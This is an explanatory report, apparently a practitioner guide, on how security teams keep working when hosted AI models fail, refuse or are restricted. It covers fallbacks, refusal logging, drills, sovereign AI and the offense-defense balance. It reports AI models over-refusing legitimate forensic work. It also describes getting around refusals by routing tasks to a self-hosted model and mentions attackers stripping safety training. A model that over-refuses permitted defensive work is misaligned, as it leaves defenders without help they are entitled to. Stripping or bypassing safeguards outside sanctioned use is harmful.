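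Switching models is much easier if the team's tools don't depend on one model. SANS advises defenders to build a harness, a layer of software that connects a model to the team's tools, so they can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. Joanna Chen, security chief at the password manager company Dashlane, gives similar advice in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*.

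The harness can also limit the damage from a weaker model. Banstola and colleagues gave their assistant a fixed set of functions that could look things up but not change anything. If an investigation went wrong, the SOC lost some time but its systems were unchanged. With the same limits, the distributor can try an unfamiliar model during a crisis at much lower risk.

### When to switch, and who decides

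| Signal | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Requests fail for 15 minutes | Move triage to the second provider | Shift lead |
| The model refuses a request during an incident | Send the task to the self-hosted model | The analyst |
| The model refuses more than 6% of a day's alerts | Move triage to the second provider | Shift lead |
| A provider or government announces a restriction | Find every tool that uses the affected models, then switch and retest them | Head of security |
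| Signs of a break-in at the provider | Disconnect and revoke keys | Shift lead disconnects; only the head of security can reconnect |

The 6% limit comes from the backlog calculation. If the model refuses a share *r* of all alerts and closes 85% of the rest, it closes 0.85 × (1 − *r*) overall. That falls below 80% once *r* passes 5.9%, or about 118 alerts a day. The backlog would then grow even without an outage.

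The limit assumes that the model refuses easy and difficult alerts equally often. If it mostly refuses alerts it would have passed to a person anyway, the team can tolerate more refusals.

The plan needs a named person and a deputy for each decision. Otherwise a shift lead at 3 a.m. may wait for permission while the backlog grows by about 67 alerts an hour. Chen makes the related point that a person will have to answer for a mistake even if an AI agent made it.

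### What data may go where

The distributor's security and legal staff agree on three rules in advance:

- Routine alerts may go to both hosted providers, after software replaces employees' names with codes.
- Attack logs, malware and notes on an open investigation stay on the self-hosted model. They may go to rented servers only if the contract lets the team delete everything afterward.
- Passwords, encryption keys and access keys never go to a hosted model.

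Chen would go further and keep such secrets away from all AI. That is a good rule for daily work but hard to follow in an investigation, because the team may want AI to list the stolen passwords in an attacker's logs. The distributor allows this on its self-hosted model and replaces the stolen passwords without waiting for the analysis to finish.

The second provider also needs this approval before an outage. If the legal department has cleared only the first, the team can't send anything to the second, even if it is online and paid for.

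### Sorting alerts without AI

Overloaded analysts tend to read only the alerts their tools rate as severe, or to silence whole categories. The survey paper *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that both habits create blind spots a skilled attacker can use. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Lee says the attacker's early scouting appeared as low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate.

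The distributor sorts alerts by what is at stake and which machine they involve. It divides its 400 daily checks among three groups:

1. **Critical systems, 150 alerts.** Analysts check every alert about warehouse controls, payments, backups and administrators' accounts, within an hour if possible.
2. **Ordinary computers and accounts, 450 alerts.** Software groups these by machine or user into about 150 bundles, and an analyst judges each bundle as a whole. Several minor probes of one machine then appear together.
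3. **The noisiest rules, 1,400 alerts.** Analysts check a random 100 and save the rest for the AI.

These numbers assume that a bundle takes no longer to check than a single alert, so the team should time a few.

The random sample can miss an attack. If an attack produces one alert among the 1,400, the analysts have a 7% chance of picking it. If it produces ten, they have about a 52% chance of picking at least one. When the AI returns, the team should have it read the saved alerts, starting with those that involve the most sensitive machines, before concluding that no attack occurred.

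Decoys can help here because their alerts need little sorting. Lee recommends planting fake passwords, accounts and servers, since an AI agent can't easily tell them from real ones. Employees have no reason to touch them, so the team investigates alerts from decoys first.

The team first drops work on policies, training materials and routine reports. Next it drops planned threat hunts, in which analysts look for intruders without an alert to start from, and then scans of code that isn't exposed to the internet. The team keeps collecting logs and containing attacks throughout. If two engineers from other projects can check alerts at the analysts' normal speed, they add 80 checks a day.

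### Do analysts lose their skills?

A plan that falls back on people works only if they can still do the job. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out growths in the colon. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

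Before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterward, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so lack of training probably doesn't explain the drop.

But the study can't show that AI caused the drop. It compared periods before and after AI arrived without random assignment, and the patients in the two groups differed. The researchers adjusted for known differences but didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. The doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

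A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after the clinics took it away. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors.

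The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of lost skill. Together, the two studies make skill loss a reasonable worry but don't establish it.

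Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for security analysts. According to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*, the research firm Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. In a survey by the security company Rapid7, 41% of respondents worried about relying on AI too much. Neither the forecast nor the survey shows that analysts have lost skills.

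Staff turnover may be a bigger problem than forgetting. Student analysts in Banstola and colleagues' university SOC stay one or two years. If a team with that much turnover gives AI to every newcomer, within two years it could have few analysts who have ever closed an alert by hand. During the study, only analysts with good SOC experience got the assistant, which is a sensible rule for other teams.

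Practice without AI keeps analysts familiar with the search tools, the order in which to look things up and what normal activity looks like in their own network. They need the same knowledge to notice AI's mistakes when it is available. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge." About two thirds of Bromiley's respondents said AI had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times.

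### Testing the fallback on old alerts

The most useful test is to replay old alerts through the fallback and count how many it closes. The sample has to be large. If the fallback closes 82% of 500 alerts, its true rate is plausibly between 79% and 85%, so it might not meet the 80% standard. If it closes 82% of a full day's 2,000 alerts, the range narrows to about 80.3% to 83.7%, and it narrowly passes.

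A model could also pass by closing every alert, so the team has to count missed attacks separately. If the team replays 60 alerts from different past attacks and the fallback catches them all, the team can be about 95% confident that the fallback misses fewer than 5% of similar alerts. Most teams haven't seen 60 real attacks, but they can add recordings of authorized test attacks. Sixty alerts from one break-in would be much weaker evidence, because a model that catches one will probably catch the rest.

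Catching more attacks can mean sending more alerts to people, as Tsegai and colleagues' system did. The distributor's analysts can handle only 100 extra alerts a day. Many teams would notice the added work but not the change in how many attacks they catch. In Bromiley's survey, 45% tracked the time and money AI saved, while 25% tracked recall, the share of real threats it caught.

The team should also test the fallback's speed. The distributor gets an alert every 43 seconds on average, so a fallback that takes five minutes to examine each one has to work on seven at once to keep up, and on more when alerts arrive in a burst. The team should also have the fallback write up an old incident that the team already understands fully. Banstola and colleagues cite an earlier study of 18 analysts and 50 incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or got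 facts wrong.

### Logging refusals

The team records each refusal with the date, the model and its version, the account, the type of task, the time lost and how the team finished the task. It counts vague answers and handovers to a weaker model as well as plain refusals. Because automatic counting can be unreliable, an analyst reads a sample of answers every month, including some that the software marked as complete.

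The team calculates a separate refusal rate for each task, since a low overall rate could hide the fact that the model refuses half of all malware requests. It also includes old attack logs in the fixed test it uses to detect changed answers, so that it can compare refusals on the same material over time. When the team complains to the provider or applies for wider access, it can show specific examples from its refusal log.

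### Practicing without AI

The distributor can practice without leaving its network less protected. One analyst at a time spends half a day checking raw alerts by hand, and each gets a turn every ten working days. The practice uses 20 of the team's 100 spare checks a day. If a backlog builds up, the team can suspend the sessions until it catches up.

Meanwhile, the AI checks the same alerts, but its answers stay hidden until the analyst has finished. A senior colleague then reviews the disagreements, which may expose mistakes by either side. Because real attacks are rare, an analyst could get a perfect score by closing every alert, so the team mixes in some old attacks. Running AI alongside other methods is already fairly common, with 41% of Bromiley's respondents comparing its analyses with those of traditional systems.

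A surprise cut-off tests whether the people and systems work together. The head of security and one engineer choose a time, and the engineer blocks the hosted model without warning the shift. They first run the test in a simulation with a replayed incident, and later with live alerts for two hours. The live test leaves about 133 alerts unread, and the AI will pass about 20 of them to people when it returns. The engineer must be able to restore access at once if a real attack begins.

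During the exercise, the engineer records how long the shift takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a useful answer from the fallback. The engineer also notes which vendors' products stop working and whether any fail without an error message. The exercise is likely to reveal expired keys and missing permissions.

Later exercises can use the other kinds of loss. In one, the model stays online but returns vague answers to questions about malware, and the analysts have to realize that it is refusing. In another, they hear that an intruder may be inside the provider's systems and have to make sure their software disconnects and stays disconnected.

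### What the Cloud Security Alliance recommends

The most detailed advice to come out of the Hugging Face attack includes a similar exercise. It appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on July 27, two weeks after the attack ended. The alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and sells training, drew on a firsthand account from Hugging Face's response team and a meeting of nearly 700 security chiefs.

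According to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026), Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic and David Cross of the software company Atlassian edited the post-mortem. The ten authors are Rich Mogull and Jim Reavis of the alliance, Rob T. Lee of SANS, Sounil Yu of Knostic, Maxim Kovalsky of Consortium Networks, Mike Johnson of the carmaker Rivian, Jen Easterly (former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA), Ariel Litvin, Michael Colao and Gary Hayslip. More than 50 others contributed.

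They divide their recommendations into three periods:

- **This week:** Set up a response team for incidents involving AI agents, with an executive in charge. List the riskiest agents, block their outgoing connections by default and give them an independent emergency shutdown. Reduce the number of long-lasting passwords and keys, and check that the organization records everything its agents do.
- **This month:** Look for attacks by connecting activity across agents, accounts and systems, not by judging one alert at a time. Check that an AI model, including a tested open-weight fallback, can analyze malicious code during a live response. Practice rebuilding systems from clean copies.
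- **This quarter:** Run a tabletop exercise with scenarios such as a rogue agent, several serious incidents at once, a model that refuses forensic work, and a sudden surge in AI use. Write interim rules on agents' identities, spending limits and how long to keep evidence. Include agents in the normal process for managing accounts.

Most of this guidance concerns attacks by AI agents. Its advice on losing AI is to test a fallback, practice responding to a refusal and reserve capacity in advance. The alliance compares reserving capacity to a retainer, the fee an organization pays an incident response firm to be available when called. A team with no fallback should probably start testing a fallback model in the first week, because hardware and legal approval can take months.

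Following the recommendation about clean copies also reduces the need for AI. The alliance prefers rebuilding a machine to reconstructing an attack from misleading logs. A team that can rebuild quickly has fewer logs to read before it can safely resume work.

The advice is sensible, but it rests largely on one unusual incident, and nobody has shown that teams that follow it recover faster. Some of the people who developed it work for companies that sell security products or training. Lee told readers to discount his enthusiasm because he was one of the authors.

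### Contracts and cost

A contract can make losing a model easier to handle, though it can't keep the model online. The distributor asks its AI providers for notice before they retire a model, a contact who answers at night, prompt notice of a break-in and a way to export its instructions and records. It asks the vendor of its alert tool which model the tool uses, whether the vendor will change it without notice and whether the distributor can connect a different one. The last answer matters most because the team's second provider can't replace the first in a tool that can't connect to it.

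The team should also check its own spending cap. AI use can rise sharply during an investigation, so a cap that suits a normal month could cut the team off during an attack. The distributor lets the shift lead raise the cap during an incident, up to an amount the finance department has approved.

Much of the cost of preparing is staff time. If the second provider charges 20 cents per alert, a monthly replay of 2,000 alerts would cost $4,800 a year, and using the provider for a 19-day loss would add $7,600. A 24-hour test each quarter on a rented server that can run GLM-5.2 would cost about $3,100 a year at the $32 an hour assumed earlier. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spends one day a week keeping everything working, that adds $30,000 a year.

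The total is about $38,000 a year, plus a desktop AI computer. Reserving the rented server to guarantee it is available would cost more. Checking every alert by hand would take 50 analysts instead of ten, and the extra 40 would cost $4 million a year at $100,000 each. All these prices are assumptions, but even large errors in them would not close the gap.

### When to hire a service firm

A small organization may not be able to maintain any of this. Most organizations lack the expertise to get around a refusal in a crisis, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*.

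An organization with fewer than about five security staff will usually do better to hire a firm for monitoring and incident response than to build its own fallback. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. A team that small can't do that even when its AI works.

Such arrangements are common. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring and digital forensics among the functions SOCs most often outsource. Some SOCs use a firm only at night, while others have it sort alerts first and pass the serious ones to their own staff. Crowley also found that these patterns have barely changed in a decade, possibly out of inertia. An older contract may therefore have no terms covering the AI the firm now uses.

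Hiring a firm can move the dependence on AI out of sight. If the firm relies on one hosted model, an outage affects all its customers at once, and they compete for the same analysts. Before signing, a customer should ask for:

- the names of the models the firm uses and the fallback for each
- results from a recent test without the main model, including how many alerts the firm closed and how many attacks it missed
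- the order in which it serves customers when it can't serve them all

The customer still has to keep working backups, its own copy of the logs and a list of its most important systems. It also needs someone available at any hour to approve shutting down a machine, because the firm may not have the authority to do so. Once a year, the customer and the firm can practice responding to an attack together with the firm's main AI switched off.

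## Would sovereign AI keep defenders from being cut off?

Sovereign AI would protect defenders from a foreign government or company that wanted to cut them off. It wouldn't prevent outages, break-ins or a ban by their own government, and it could leave them with weaker models. For most security work, a country can get similar protection much more cheaply by running existing open-weight models.

After the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, European politicians renewed their calls for sovereign AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as countries controlling the models, computing infrastructure and data they depend on. A security team needs to be able to keep working without the consent of another state or a foreign company, and some kinds of sovereignty don't guarantee that.

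### What "sovereign" can mean

Data sovereignty concerns where an organization keeps its data and whose laws apply there. A German hospital could use an American model in a Frankfurt data center and never send its logs abroad, but the American provider could still turn the model off. Local storage doesn't fully protect the data either. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry that the company couldn't guarantee it would never hand French data to US authorities without France's permission.

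A country can also own the computers, so that no foreign cloud company can close a customer's account. But the computers are of little use if a foreign provider can withdraw the model that runs on them. A country controls a model, even one it didn't train, if it has a copy of the weights and can run them without anyone's permission.

Cisco Talos uses "operational sovereignty" to mean that an organization has the final say over what its AI may do. Talos wants the organization to set its own safeguards, not to remove them all. If a team lacks this control, it can get refusals even from a domestic model, and the provider can change the model's behavior in an update without telling anyone.

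A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to who controls it. A SOC in Lyon that runs China's GLM-5.2 on its own server controls both the model and its limits. If the same SOC uses a French company's hosted model, the French company controls both.

### How quickly each layer can stop

| Layer | Who can stop it | How soon defenders would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments that control exports, mainly the United States | Months or years, because installed chips keep running |
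| Data center and power | The owner, the local government or an attacker | At once |
| Cloud software | The cloud company or a government with power over it | Hours to days |
| Hosted model | The provider or a government with power over it | Hours |
| Downloaded model | Only someone with control of the hardware | Not at all, though the model becomes outdated |
| Model and software updates | The developer | Weeks to months |
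| Security data, such as lists of known flaws | Whoever runs or pays for the service | Days, as new flaws appear |

Chips are the layer that Europe and most other regions have the least control over, but losing access to new ones would also take the longest to affect defenders. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. The next administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect. Even if the rule had survived, a SOC could have kept using the chips it already had. That could change if chips could be disabled remotely. Nvidia says its chips have no off switch, but some US lawmakers proposed in 2025 requiring exported chips to report their location.

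Defenders can lose access to security data much faster than to chips, though the data gets less attention. Security tools around the world use the CVE list, a shared catalog of known software flaws that the US government pays for. In April 2025, the public learned that the contract to run it would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract at the last moment, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a European database the following month. A team that hosts its own model still needs such a list, because the model's training data won't include a flaw published last week.

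A country that wants to keep its defenders working should first secure the layers of its AI supply that can stop within hours or days, by keeping local copies of models and security data before spending heavily on chip factories.

### Who got the restricted models in 2026

In April, the UK's AI Security Institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it first, although comparable US organizations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from pre-launch tests of such a system, and gave no reason, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

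Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would lose access to both companies' new models. The institute published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have cut it off.

The EU waited longer for access to Mythos. In April, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic about Mythos but couldn't test it, according to The Decoder. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use.

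At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, the first EU agency chosen, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In June, it added 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO is also a Glasswing member.

ENISA didn't start testing until September because it first had to agree with Anthropic on secure access, and then the June order delayed it further. It received Mythos 5 for defensive use only, and not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

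That delay used up much of the head start Glasswing was supposed to give defenders. In its June announcement, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. A three-month wait is a quarter to half of that period.

OpenAI moved faster. In April, it began vetting members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In May, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities (Quartz, 2026). By September 10, ENISA had also received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

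Europeans could therefore turn to a second American company when the first kept them waiting. But the US government has influence over both. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that the government would have to approve both companies' lists of partners. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said companies take part voluntarily.

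Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply through the company's verification program and mentions no nationality limit. Foreign teams that are accepted will still depend on a company that had to shut out all foreign nationals in June.

### What governments are building

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on July 7, 2026, says that access to the most advanced models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". The Commission wants to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how providers should give European organizations access, and on what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws it. The plan creates no new duties for providers, so it can't force them to keep a model running.

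The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. ENISA and the Commission's research center plan to launch a secure platform by the end of the year where hospitals, power companies and public authorities can try out AI in simulated networks. Participants will bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. The platform could help them compare a hosted model with a possible fallback, but it won't supply a model if they lose access.

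The European Commission will run a "Grand Challenge" in which companies and researchers develop AI specifically for cybersecurity (European Commission, 2026). The EU's largest investments in computing have broader aims. On November 13, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven AI gigafactories (large computing centers) for about €30 billion. The news agency Xinhua reported that she put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more.

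At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. The news site EUbusiness reported that the plan would focus on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. The target is very ambitious, because the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Fortune, which leaves about 10% for all other countries combined.

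Governments outside Europe are also paying for national AI. In March 2024, India approved a five-year program that includes subsidized computing and homegrown models, at a cost of about $1.25 billion. South Korea pledged about $390 million in 2025 to five teams building national models. Both programs are for general use rather than cyber defense.

South Korea's experience shows how hard full independence is. In January 2026, the government dropped two of the five teams. One was led by the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models. The country also relies on American chips. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 of them to South Korea's government and companies.

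### The case for a national model

The best argument for sovereign AI is about finding flaws rather than reading logs. If only foreign organizations have the best model for this work, they can learn about weaknesses in a country's systems before its own defenders do. Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, while most European authorities were still waiting for access.

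Foreign defenders do benefit from some of that work. When an American company fixes a flaw in Linux, a bank in Madrid can install the same fix. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to check software that a Spanish city wrote for its own water system. The city would need its own access to a good model, or help from a Spanish firm that had access.

A country with a credible model of its own would also be in a stronger position to negotiate, because a supplier has less reason to offer generous terms to a customer with no alternative. The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to official figures that Fortune cites.

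### The objections

The most serious objection is that a national model may not be good enough. France's Mistral Large 4, for example, is well behind Amazon's Ergo at programming. A team that had to use a much weaker national model every day could lose more from missed attacks than it would from a rare cut-off. It would be better to use the best available model and keep the national one as a fallback.

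Large projects also lose value while they are being built, because open-weight models keep improving. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions won't fully stop valuable technology from spreading. Suppose a gigafactory takes two years to build, and open-weight models stay seven months behind hosted ones on security tasks. When it opens, anyone could download a model as good as the hosted models of 17 months from now. The gigafactory would still be useful for running that model, but using it to train a new one would help defenders much less.

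That argument fails if export controls or safety concerns stop developers from publishing their best weights. Being able to train a model protects against that, but it is expensive, especially if dozens of countries each pay for it separately, and it still relies on foreign chips.

A government can also cut off its own defenders. In June, parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On June 17, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had received full access only about a week earlier. Glasswing was more than two months old by the time of that report.

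The EU has similar powers. Since August 2, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to ask the provider of a powerful general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it if the provider breaks the rules on serious risks. These powers may be sensible, but they would apply to a European model too.

Better access also doesn't help a government that lacks the staff to act on the results. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) raises the question of institutional capacity as well as access. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. A country short of engineers for this work might gain more from hiring them than from building another data center.

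### Promises of access

An agreement between governments would cost far less than a national model. The June order barred foreigners without a license, according to Techzine, so the most useful agreement would grant licenses in advance. These could cover named agencies, hospitals and power companies in allied countries, and guarantee them several months' notice before a license ends. The United States set a precedent in 2024, when it exempted Australia and the UK from many license requirements for arms exports.

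But a government can break or suspend such a promise. The United States has arrangements with more than a dozen allies that let each side ask the other to put its defense orders first, but they aren't binding. In December 2025, amid trade disputes, the United States paused a technology agreement it had signed with the UK three months earlier. Allies are most likely to need an access agreement when relations between them are bad, which is also when it is most likely to fail.

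European law offers another route to access, but only for officials evaluating a model's risks. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that the EU would use its AI Act powers to get access to Mythos from August "if needed". Those powers don't entitle a hospital's security team to use the model. If the US government had forbidden foreign access, an American provider would also be unable to obey both it and the EU.

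Agreements with companies are easier to reach but no more reliable. The UK institute relied on AI companies volunteering their models. The Next Web reported that, after the Mythos 5.1 decision, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

### Shared servers running open models

Allied countries can protect themselves against a broken promise by keeping copies of open-weight models on servers they control. This is much cheaper than it sounds because the servers only have to run the models, not train them.

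Suppose a country wants an emergency service for 1,000 hospitals, utilities and public agencies, and each has one five-day emergency a year. On average, about 14 would need the service at once (1,000 × 5 ÷ 365). If the emergencies came at random times, 30 servers would almost always be enough to give each organization in an emergency its own.

A widespread attack would need more servers. If there were 100 servers and 300 victims, three victims would have to share each server. At $350,000 each, the price assumed earlier for a server that can run GLM-5.2, the 100 servers would cost $35 million. Each year, electricity would add about $1.3 million and 20 engineers about $3 million. The purchase price is roughly a thousandth of the planned spending on gigafactories.

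Several allies could reduce the risk from any one government by sharing the service. If three countries each kept a full copy of the model and a third of the servers, a ban in one would leave the other two with two thirds of the capacity. The countries would have to agree in advance on who gets priority, and each organization would still need a way to reach the servers if its internet connection failed.

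Such a service would cover the work defenders need most urgently during an attack, such as reconstructing events and listing stolen passwords. It couldn't replace Mythos for finding the most difficult flaws, so allied governments still have good reason to negotiate advance licenses for that work, though they would have less to lose if the talks failed.

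## Does depending on a few providers favor the attacker?

On most days, relying on a few AI providers probably helps defenders more than attackers, because those providers offer better models than most attackers can run. The advantage can shift to attackers when many security teams lose access at the same time for several days, especially if the teams have no model of their own.

### How the offense-defense balance changes

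The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that it can change simply because both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other.

In the paper's model, a system has *N* undiscovered flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it too. On average, the attacker has *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* usable flaws.

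Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has only 9 again, because the defender has found nearly everything. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what happens if the defender loses half its ability to find flaws and the attacker loses nothing.

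| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |

Defenders' loss of access hardly matters when both sides have poor tools, but it leaves the attacker with more than five times as many usable flaws when both have very good ones. Losing access should therefore do more harm as AI improves, provided that defenders fix what they find.

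The balance between attackers and defenders depends on more than finding flaws. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn considered how better AI would affect each argument, listed 44 likely effects and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Lohn was more worried in a later article. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports Lohn's argument that adaptive, large-scale AI attacks could break down "defense in depth", the practice of placing several imperfect barriers in an intruder's way.

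### Proposals to give defenders better AI

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino et al., 2025) proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders better or earlier AI than attackers. Developers would release low-risk abilities widely, give riskier ones to selected defenders first, and limit the most dangerous to a few trusted groups. Project Glasswing and Daybreak work roughly this way.

Differential access also makes defenders more dependent on providers. A team that gets its advantage from a restricted model can lose it in an afternoon, as Glasswing partners did when the June order cut off their access to Mythos 5. The order did not affect attackers who were using downloaded models.

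The benefits are also uneven. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper from IAPS, a think tank that promotes differential access, notes that Glasswing's launch partners were large technology firms, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved. Millions of organizations use those firms' products, so many defenders benefit when the firms fix a flaw. But an article in Lawfare, a national security publication, points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into better defenses at the organizations that most need them.

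### The argument that dependence helps attackers

The argument has four steps:

1. Security teams follow their AI providers' rules and put up with refusals.
2. Attackers can use models that have no such rules.
3. Many security teams depend on the same few providers, so one failure can weaken them all at once.
4. An attacker can wait for such a failure, or cause one, and strike while the teams are weak.

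Each step is at least partly true, but the evidence gets thinner toward the end of the list.

### Rules that bind only defenders

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a structural disadvantage. An attacker can pick a model without safety training or train the refusals away, while a company's security team usually has to use the tools its employer has approved. The Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, calls this "guardrail asymmetry" in *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*.

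Hugging Face escaped the asymmetry by changing models, and other teams can remove much of the disadvantage by preparing a fallback model.

Defenders would face other limits even if no model ever refused them. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why in September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no such signal. A defensive mistake can also do serious damage, such as when a bad firewall rule shuts down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

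Some of the attacker's advantage would remain with any model, which weakens the case against hosted providers in particular. A team that lets AI give advice but not change systems can still contain an attack without it, though more slowly, which limits the damage from losing AI.

There is good evidence that attackers can get AI without the providers' consent. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed their low cost largely to attackers combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

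Open models are easy to get and cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Attackers who buy from the illegal resellers also depend on hosted models, so an outage at Anthropic would interrupt an attacker using stolen access to Claude. But the attacker could usually wait until the next day, while a defender in the middle of an incident couldn't.

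### The old argument about monoculture

In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security experts warned about shared dependence on Microsoft Windows in a paper called *CyberInsecurity*. They compared the dominance of Windows to a monoculture, where every farmer in a region plants the same crop and one disease can destroy the whole harvest. If nearly every computer has the same flaw, one attack can spread to nearly all of them. They wanted governments and companies to use a wider mix of systems.

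The trade association CCIA, which released the paper, was then fighting Microsoft over antitrust. Critics replied that a single system is easier to patch and that a company with several systems needs experts in each. A small organization may well be safer with one well-maintained system than with three neglected ones.

A security product caused one of the clearest failures from dependence on a shared provider. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting otherwise unrelated airlines and hospitals on the same morning.

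Losing a hosted model is milder, because the customers' own computers keep running. The danger comes from the number of teams that need help at once. Suppose 1,000 organizations each lose their AI for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages are unrelated, about five organizations are without AI at any moment, and incident response firms can easily help them. If the outages have a common cause, all 1,000 organizations need help during the same 44 hours, and far more of them go without it.

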